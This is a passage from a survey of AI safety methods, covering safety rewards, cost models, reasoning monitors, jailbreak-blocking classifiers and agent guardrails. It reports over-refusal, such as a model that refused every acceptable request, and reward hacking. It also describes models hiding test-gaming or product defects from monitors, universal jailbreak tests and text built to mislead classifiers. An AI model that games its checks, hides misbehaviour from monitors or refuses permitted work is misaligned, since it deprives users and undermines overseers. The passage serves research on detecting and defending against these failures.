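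People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training for preferences alone had increased violations. But the method did not help with the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect participants from distressing material. Sparrow also found web pages that supported some of the forbidden answers.

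Training also increased some biases that only show up across many answers, so a critic that evaluates one conversation at a time can't detect them. On one test of gender stereotypes, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, where zero means no preference for stereotypical answers.

*Rule-based rewards* reduce the need for human labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe this method, which they developed at OpenAI. A grader, which is another language model, estimates whether simple statements about an answer are true, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer criticises the user". The total reward is

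R_total = R + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R is the ordinary helpfulness reward, φᵢ is the probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. Training sets the weights so that better answers score at least 1 point higher than worse ones. With about 20 weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The desired answer depends on the request. A refusal is ideal if someone asks for advice on committing a crime, but unacceptable if someone asks how to stop a computer program. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions, and generated the other training examples automatically.

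Human evaluators then compared three versions of a large model, without knowing which was which.

| Training data or reward | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards best balanced safety against needless refusals, but human labels gave the safest model. On 790 unsafe requests from real users, a separate safety classifier accepted 98.8% of the answers from the model trained with human labels and 95.2% from the model trained with rule-based rewards. A developer who considers one harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal might prefer human labels.

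In an early run, the model trained with human labels refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set and still got a perfect safety score. The labelled data contained too few examples of needless refusals ranked low. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before making the comparison above.

Models trained with smaller graders also refused more acceptable requests, though they remained about as safe. The largest grader was 94% accurate on the hand-labelled answers, while the smallest was 44% accurate. When the rules change, developers can edit the statements and fit new weights without collecting thousands of new comparisons from crowdworkers, but they still need to check that the grader judges the new statements accurately.

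### Successors to Safe RLHF

Several later methods address the weakness of a limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) introduces *HC-RLHF*, which requires the policy to meet its safety constraint with high statistical confidence. Its main comparison plots reward against harm, as scored by the trained reward and cost models. The confidence requirement protects against an unlucky sample of answers, but not against harm that the cost model does not detect.

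*RAD*, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs and can give extra weight to the worst answers. On harmful requests not used in training, several versions of RAD won more comparisons with Safe RLHF than they lost, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

Other researchers have tried to simplify training. *BSO* (2026) points out that Safe RLHF is complex and resource-intensive because it needs reinforcement learning, a multiplier and two extra models. One alternative, CDPO, re-ranks the answers in existing pairs by reward minus λ times cost, then trains the language model on the new rankings. Another, CAN, calculates the best multiplier in advance. Both still need a cost model, but only to score a fixed set of answers. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that supervised methods like these can match and often exceed reinforcement learning.

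A cost model can also be used after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original training method, including its multiplier rule, to models that also process images.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier but, like Ding's method, changes both updates to reduce oscillation.

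*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares a new method, PbCRL, with Safe RLHF and with training for reward alone. The paper measures win rates against the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Measured cost | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | −0.57 | 60.7% | 72.5% |
| Safe RLHF | −2.97 | 76.5% | 79.4% |
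| PbCRL | −3.03 | 82.1% | 80.7% |

From the first row to the second, the cost falls by 2.4 and the harmlessness win rate rises by 15.8 points. The cost then falls by a further 0.06, which at the same rate would raise the win rate by only 0.4 points, but it rises by 5.6 points. Some of the difference may be noise, but it suggests that two models with almost the same measured cost can differ noticeably in how harmful their answers are.

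### When the policy outgrows its cost model

Like other critics used in training, a cost model faces distribution shift, because the policy moves towards answers that the cost model was never trained on. If the cost model underestimates the harm in some of these answers, the measured cost can keep falling while the actual harm stays the same or rises.

Selection can have this effect even if the policy's weights don't change. In *best-of-N* sampling, a system writes N answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, pass the safety model, and earn more reward than any harmless answer. A system that writes one answer returns one of these 1% of the time, but a system that writes 100 answers and uses the same safety model returns one 63% of the time.

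*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls this *safety hacking* and measures it with two classifiers. One determines which answers the system may return, and the other, which is not used in the selection, tests whether the returned answer is safe. More generally, training against an imperfect detector can teach a model to satisfy the detector instead of the constraint.

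*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained a policy with rewards from Jev, a safety judge that outputs probabilities, and used an independent model, Qwen3Guard, as the reference for harm. The amount of harm that Jev missed fell during training in all 11 runs, but in most of them Jev missed a larger share of the harm that remained.

These two results are compatible. Suppose a policy first writes 50 harmful answers per thousand and the judge passes 5 of them. After training, the policy writes 4 and the judge passes 2. Users receive fewer harmful answers, but the judge now misses half of the harmful answers the policy writes instead of a tenth. A developer who assumed the miss rate was still 10% would underestimate the remaining harm. The type of reward also mattered. When training used only Jev's yes-or-no verdicts, a Llama model met the study's criterion for harm escaping the judge.

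A policy can also satisfy a safety critic by becoming useless, as happened in the early run by Mu and colleagues. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts needless refusals and stock safe-sounding answers as reward hacking, and detects them with a judge that is not used in training.

How often models exploit an imperfect reward depends heavily on the task. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test of tool use in which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

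### Can developers rely on a vulnerable helper?

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this problem threatens most plans for making advanced AI safe. These plans use helpers, such as reward models, to train or check a main system, and they fail if the main system can exploit its helpers.

The argument depends on the claim that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit any current learned system. FAR.AI's main example is KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit because they are trained to beat opponents.

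The danger also depends on whether training encourages the main system to exploit the helper's errors. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for RLHF, where the main system gains reward by raising the helper's score, even if that score is wrong. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, which trains a model to match examples, and for tools that only inspect a finished model.

If people notice during training that the policy is exploiting the cost model, they can label the policy's new answers, and developers can retrain the cost model on them to correct the error. FAR.AI accepts that this helps but doubts that it is enough, because the policy may find errors faster than people can label them, or may learn to fool the people too. Even after repeated retraining, reward models still give high scores to gibberish, so developers penalise policies for moving too far from the original model.

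Safe RLHF relied on both retraining and such a penalty, and people found much less harm in its final answers. This supports the reply, at least for harms that crowdworkers can recognise. But despite new labels, the cost model's accuracy at separating harmful from harmless answers fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third, perhaps because the later answers were harder to judge. Dai and colleagues didn't run the same training without new cost models, so it is unclear how much retraining contributed.

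### Training for a monitor without training on its verdicts

Developers can reduce a model's incentive to exploit the critic by keeping the critic's verdicts out of training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model, the *monitor*, can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is about to do. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train models to keep revealing this in their reasoning, without using a monitor's judgements or any labels of bad behaviour.

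For each question x, the model writes n pieces of reasoning z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for output oᵢ is

(1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the output's length and p is the probability that the model gives to the output after the reasoning shown. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the alternatives. Suppose its probability is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the bracket equals log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 in all four cases, the reasoning says nothing about which output will follow, and the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

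A constraint, enforced by an adaptive multiplier, limits how far the model may change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. This makes it harder for the model to give familiar reasoning a new meaning.

In one experiment, the researchers started with a programming model that often passed the tests it was shown but failed hidden ones. Its reasoning concealed this behaviour, which they call hacking. They then measured how well a fixed monitor detected hacks from the reasoning alone, using the hidden tests as an independent check.

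| Model | Programs that were hacks | Correct programs | Hacks detected | False alarms on other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Trained with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Before the new training, 86% of all programs were hacks, but the monitor flagged only about 1.6% of programs, so a developer who relied on it would have missed nearly all the hacks.

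Training without the constraint gave the highest detection rate but also many false alarms. Based on the average rates, only about a quarter of the programs that the monitor flagged would be hacks, compared with nearly four fifths when training included the constraint. The constrained version also wrote more than twice as many correct programs, but the monitor missed more than 60% of the hacks that version still wrote.

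Much of the improvement came from the model more often writing reasoning that led to correct code, which left fewer hacks to detect. In another experiment, a customer-support model had learned to hide product defects. After training with the constraint, it denied a defect in 24.5% of the relevant cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor detected 93.1% of the remaining deception, up from 39.5%.

The researchers deliberately created these faults. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger models, and whether its benefits survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor.

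## Classifiers that screen language models in use

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs, much as Redwood's injury classifier screened sentences of fan fiction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built such a screen to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse these requests, but users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past this training.

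Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, aim to stop *universal* jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. They argue that an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't check them. They illustrate this with a hypothetical 50-step process, in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help and 50% with partial help. With full help throughout, the whole process succeeds about 8% of the time. If a guarded model gives full help on 60% of the steps and partial help on the rest, each step succeeds 77% of the time on average, and the whole process succeeds about twice in a million attempts. The calculation probably exaggerates the protection, because it assumes that one failed step ends the process, whereas a real person could ask again.

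### From written rules to training examples

The rules are a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted categories. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model trained only to be helpful, so that it rarely refuses, writes requests in each category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content in many forms. They also add ordinary harmless text from contractors.

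The permitted categories are as important as the forbidden ones. Adding examples from the permitted categories improved detection by over 40% compared with using only general harmless text. Developers set each classifier's threshold according to how many false positives they can accept. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons research, they have to set the threshold high, and more harmful text gets through.

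To cover a new danger, developers write new categories, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. They don't need the thousands of human judgements that Safe RLHF required.

### Judging an unfinished answer

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole request, and the output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it. Chatbots show users text as the model produces it, and the system can't take back what a user has read. The output classifier therefore rescores the answer after every *token* (a word or part of a word), and the system stops the answer once a score exceeds the threshold.

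The training labels, however, apply to complete answers. The main part of the output classifier's loss is

Σₜ ℓ(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, pₜ is the classifier's probability of harm after t tokens, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to describe a weapon. The paragraph then appears once with each label, so the loss is smallest when the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5. A threshold low enough to catch harm early might then stop both answers.

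Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each token's score with the highest score so far. This matches how the system works in use, because an answer can't resume after one high score has stopped it. For the successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead weight each token's loss in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the score before its conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If zₜ is −4 in the harmless paragraph and 3 in the description of the weapon, a token in the paragraph gets about a thousandth of the weight. The classifier can therefore rate the paragraph as harmless with almost no increase in its loss. In a harmless answer, the largest weights fall on the highest scores, so training penalises false alarms heavily.

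A classifier can flag a harmful answer too late. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the 2025 system stopped 117 answers only after they had revealed harmful information.

### Tests of the first version

In the first large test, 183 people attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten dangerous questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of real traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

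The software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues found that nine reports answered more than six questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives, but none answered more than five in as much detail as that model. How much such partial success matters depends on how many steps an attacker could complete without help.

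A later version covered only chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and had a longer list of permitted topics. Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

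Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier test had lasted two months with no such result, but it used a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic.

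The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them after noticing suspicious activity.

### A cheaper successor

The 2025 output classifier doesn't receive the user's request, so it can miss a harmful answer that looks harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This increased computation by half, so they added a classifier that uses less computation to check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check, not a refusal.

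In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude's own network already computes as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This may explain why the probe and a classifier worked better together than two classifiers did.

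In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
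| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of compute, but its improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the 2025 design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%. The two intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

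The evidence on security is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were as vulnerable as the two-stage version without the probe, and attempts were independent, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the 2025 design's vulnerability rate, this would happen about 12% of the time.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Participants in the reward programme had also found none for the two-stage version without the probe, but outside experts later succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools.

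The probe also makes the system harder to reuse with another language model. It depends on the internal numbers of one particular model, so each new model needs its own probe, whereas a classifier that reads only text can screen any model's answers.

### Catching what the model already refuses

A classifier adds protection only when the language model would otherwise have answered. In the automated test of the 2025 system, 86% of attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds using their own collection of jailbreak attempts, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

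Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, applied the same standard to seven other monitors, with much worse results. The study took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and had a language model rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. The protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, responded to each request eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

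The model answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer wording. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer as harmful when judged against the original request, so the model was not simply answering a milder question.

The monitors were four text classifiers, two trained probes, and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state with its average state on harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary requests. The first two columns of figures below are for indirect wording.

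| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on requests that the model answered than on those it refused. But the study's title overstates the result for the best monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges requests against a written policy. Among indirect requests, this monitor caught about 193 that the model refused and 187 that the model answered.

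Pairing monitors hardly helped. At the same total false positive rate of 1%, only one of 21 pairs missed fewer of the 344 requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and only when Karne averaged the pair's scores. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with their combination, but they trained both parts for one narrow subject and tested them on deliberate attacks.

The monitors and the model shared the weakness of treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's internal state changed on average between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests. Adding that change to the guard's internal state while it processed an indirect request, without altering the text, raised the share of answered requests it flagged from 26% to 100%. Adding a change measured only on harmless requests raised it to 96%.

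### Training a guard to ignore wording

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Before retraining, it caught 24% of the indirect test requests that the model answered. Training on the harmful requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three wordings raised it to 98%.

However, the version trained on all three wordings flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, up from 0.6% before retraining. Its only deliberately indirect training examples were harmful, so it had learned to flag indirect wording itself. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings reduced these false positives to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered requests.

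This version still flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one asking how to "kill" a computer process. The original guard had flagged 0.4%. Karne lowered the 9.4% rate to 4.8% by adding more harmless requests with such words and penalising changes to the guard's scores on harmless text.

Karne also tried a simpler remedy. It took the version trained on the original wording and added to its training data harmless requests from an existing test set that resemble harmful ones. The share of answered requests the guard caught fell to 4%. The added requests were mostly indirect, so the guard had learned that indirect requests are safe. As with Anthropic's permitted categories, the harmless examples largely determined what the classifier learned.

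Karne did not test Anthropic's system, so these results do not transfer directly to it. The seven monitors judged only the request, whereas an output or exchange classifier can also detect harm in the answer, however politely the user asked. The study also used only single requests in English and mostly tested one protected model, though the main results held for a second.

### Predicting the effects of an agent's actions

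An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or controlling a robot. An agent's action can do harm even if the command looks harmless. For example, a command to publish a statistical report is ordinary, but it does harm if the file still contains private identifiers. A *predictive guardrail* therefore uses a second model to predict an action's consequences before the agent carries it out.

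In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a predictor the agent's task and history, its proposed action and the safety rules. The predictor judged whether the action was risky, which rules it would break and why. In the main comparison, the predictor was the same general language model that ran the agent, so one trained specifically on violations might do better.

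The researchers compared agents without predictions, agents that could consult the predictor but ignore its advice, and agents that had to propose another action when the guardrail blocked a risky one. The digital tasks had rules about which tools, files and information the agent could use. In the simulated household tasks, a safe success meant the agent reached its goal and passed every safety check. Each cell below gives the result without predictions, then the result with blocking. The digital results are scores out of 100.

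| Agent's model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking reduced violations in the digital tasks for all four models, though two completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash completed more tasks safely with blocking. On average, blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens per digital task and 3.2 times as many per household task.

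Optional advice had no consistent effect. On digital tasks, it changed the safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe successes was 5.5 percentage points lower than without the option. The predictions can't have caused that drop, so differences of a few points in the household results may be due to chance.

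To test the predictions separately, Zhao and colleagues had seven models judge recorded runs. Several models missed a much larger share of the risks at later steps than at the next step, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy is a poor measure because most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that flags nothing is 95% accurate.

The researchers also altered the predictions given to the Qwen agent in the digital tasks. Replacing them with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but reduced completion by 10.5. Inverting the predictions produced a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so some of the safety gain from blocking may come from the interruption itself. But the agent finished more of its work with the genuine predictions, so their content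 was probably useful too.

### What the input has to contain

Screening classifiers work best when the violation is visible in the text and developers can define it with examples of both allowed and prohibited content. Errors rise when telling the two apart takes expertise. The 2025 classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set, but 26% of those in a much harder scientific one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

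A larger classifier doesn't help if its input lacks the fact needed to decide. Developers can sometimes add that fact, as they do by giving the exchange classifier the request. Intent is harder to add, because a safety inspector and a poisoner can send the same question word for word. Karne's retraining made a guard less sensitive to how people phrase a harmful aim, but the aim still has to be apparent from the request.

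A guardrail can miss an action's later effects even when it knows the next step perfectly. In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the Qwen agent's predictions with real outcomes by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. To prevent them, a guardrail would have to look several steps ahead, where the predictors were least reliable.

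## Classifiers tested on rules they were not trained on

Anthropic's screening classifiers need retraining on new examples whenever the rules change. The Pong Blocker worked with other agents, and the robots' safety critics carried over to similar tasks, but the rule stayed the same in both cases. A classifier built from a language model might apply a new rule without retraining, because it can take the rule as text.

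Training can fix a single rule in a classifier's weights. The classifier then receives a case x, such as a conversation, and outputs P(violation | x). Alternatively, a classifier can receive the text of a rule r with each case and output P(violation | r, x), so developers can change the rule by editing its text. Sparrow's rule model received rules as text, but its developers tested it on rules they had used in training.

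Including the rule in the input doesn't ensure that the classifier uses it. Suppose the parcel company trains one classifier on two rules, but asks about pavements only for trips in town and about speeding only for trips on motorways. The classifier can fit the training data without reading the rule, by flagging pavement driving in town and speeding on motorways. If it learns to do this and the company then asks whether a van was speeding in town, its answer will depend on whether the van drove on the pavement. To prevent this, the company has to ask both questions about the same trips, including trips for which the answers differ.

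### From a list of harms to any written rule

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, falls between the two designs. Meta trained it on a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm, but users can put a different list in the prompt. Martin and Roger (2026) write in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that it generalised to criteria outside its training. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) write in *DynaGuard* that this ability is limited outside subjects related to toxic content.

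Companies often need rules on subjects that standard lists of harms don't cover, such as refunds. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard to handle rules it was not trained on. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. A conversation violates a policy if the chatbot breaks any of the policy's rules. Language models also wrote the conversations, and GPT-4o labelled them one rule at a time. People who checked 743 examples agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

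DynaGuard has to judge a whole policy at once, which is harder than judging a single rule. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of acceptable conversations for each rule, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of them under a policy with ten rules.

The training mixture combined 40,000 of the new examples with 40,000 from four existing datasets on harmful content. Hoover and colleagues turned the labels in those datasets into simple policies, such as "Do not print harmful content". A third of the training examples included reasoning before the verdict. Reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples followed. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and its policies share no rules with the training data.

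The results are F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms:

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of violations the classifier flags, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. A classifier that flags everything scores 67 if half the cases are violations.

DynaGuard scored 73.1 on the new rules, compared with 20.9 for WildGuard and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3, even though Hoover and colleagues had entered each policy into Llama Guard 3 as a custom category. The gaps were much smaller on six tests of ordinary harms, where DynaGuard averaged 81.1, WildGuard 80.0 and Llama Guard 3 72.1. Qwen3-8B, the general language model from which Hoover and colleagues made DynaGuard, scored 60.7 on the new rules without any training as a guard. A general instruction-following model therefore did much better on new rules than guards trained on fixed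 lists of harms.

Hoover and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on different mixtures of data.

| Training data | F1, ordinary harms | F1, new DynaBench rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 harm examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 DynaBench examples | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 40,000, half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 80,000, half of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on varied company rules raised the score for ordinary harms by 27 points, even though those rules included no list of harms. Training on harms raised the score for company rules by less than 7 points. The harm examples also came with written policies, so presenting rules as text was not enough to produce the larger gain. The variety of the rules probably mattered, though the two datasets also differ in subject.

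Reasoning helped mainly with unfamiliar kinds of rule. When Hoover and colleagues trained the small model on DynaBench labels alone, it scored 75.9 on the new company rules and 53.2 on ordinary harms. Adding reasoning and reinforcement learning barely changed the company-rules score, at 75.4, but raised the ordinary-harms score to 68.0.

### Training on one question and testing on another

DynaGuard learned thousands of rules together, so its results don't show the effect of training on any one rule. Martin and Roger, of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, trained classifiers on one question at a time and tested them on other questions.

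The classifiers are Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. The prompt contains a rule, a transcript and an instruction to answer "1" if the transcript matches the rule and "0" if not. The classifier's score is P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)), so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to improve this one-token answer.

One training set had 50,000 invented conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyber attack or similar harm. Another had 50,000 about chemical harm. A deliberately unrelated set had 25,000 film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. The main test used transcripts of AI agents doing computing tasks. In some, the agent also carried out a dangerous task that nobody had requested. The 4,000 transcripts came from four simulated environments. Martin and Roger used two environments for direct training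 on the target question and the other two for testing.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For strong classifiers, they used a variant that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters most in use.

Training on cyber harm recovered 75% of the improvement that direct training gave on the agent transcripts. If direct training had raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.92, for example, training on cyber harm would have raised it to 0.89. Training on the chemical conversations or the film reviews recovered less of it. Similarity of subject therefore seems to matter, although all three sets taught the classifier to answer a question about a text with a single digit.

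In a second test, the classifier had to detect whether a model reasoning about a biology question was also secretly working on a maths problem. Training on film reviews helped more than Martin and Roger expected. They attribute this partly to the fact that the original model was very poorly calibrated on that test, meaning its confidence didn't match its accuracy. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising or lowering them all by the same amount would not change it. Calibration can explain the improvement only if the original scores were distorted more for some cases than for others.

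The cyber conversations also helped when developers already had some agent transcripts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, adding more cyber conversations still helped when they outnumbered the agent transcripts 14 to 1.

Some resistance to manipulation transferred too. Martin and Roger edited users' messages in the cyber data to include text designed to mislead the classifier. Training on these examples made the classifier harder to mislead when similar text appeared in an agent's messages, though the size of the effect depended on the learning rate.

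Rewording the rule or asking for "yes" or "no" instead of a digit did not reduce performance, so the classifier had not simply memorised a prompt. However, a classifier that ignored the rule would also pass this check.

### Overflowing and sticking

Martin and Roger found two cases in which trained classifiers did stop following the rule in the prompt. They call one *overflowing*, which means applying a broader rule than the prompt states. A model trained to detect cyber attacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation when asked whether a conversation was a cyber attack. The acceptable conversations in its training data were legitimate requests about computer security and included no harmful requests on other subjects, so "flag anything harmful" fitted the data as well as "flag cyber attacks".

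The other failure, *sticking*, is when the model keeps answering the old question. After training on harm, the model was asked "Is the user French?" about conversations like those in its training data. It answered yes when the conversation was harmful, although it had answered correctly before training. Sticking didn't appear in the main test. Martin and Roger attribute this to the agent transcripts being different enough from the cyber conversations.

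Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original classification task. These instructions vary widely, so the model presumably has to read each one to answer it well.

The order of the two stages matters. In an experiment with agent transcripts, Martin and Roger used 3,000 classification examples, each with a one-token answer, and 200,000 instruction examples with answers of about 4,000 tokens. When they mixed the two sets, the classification answers had very little influence, because ordinary training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. Training on classification first and instructions second preserved most of the benefit. Weighting the classification answers 125 times as heavily in a mixed set also helped.

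Developers who introduce a new rule may have no labelled examples of it. Martin and Roger had a model reason about each unlabelled transcript before judging it, trained the model to give the same verdicts without reasoning, and repeated this five times. The final model performed nearly as well as one trained on correct labels. This works only if the model's reasoned judgements are already fairly good, because any mistake they share would become a training label.

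### The same image under different rules

Martin and Roger changed the rule and the material together in their main test. To find out whether a classifier follows the rule, researchers can change the rule while keeping the case fixed.

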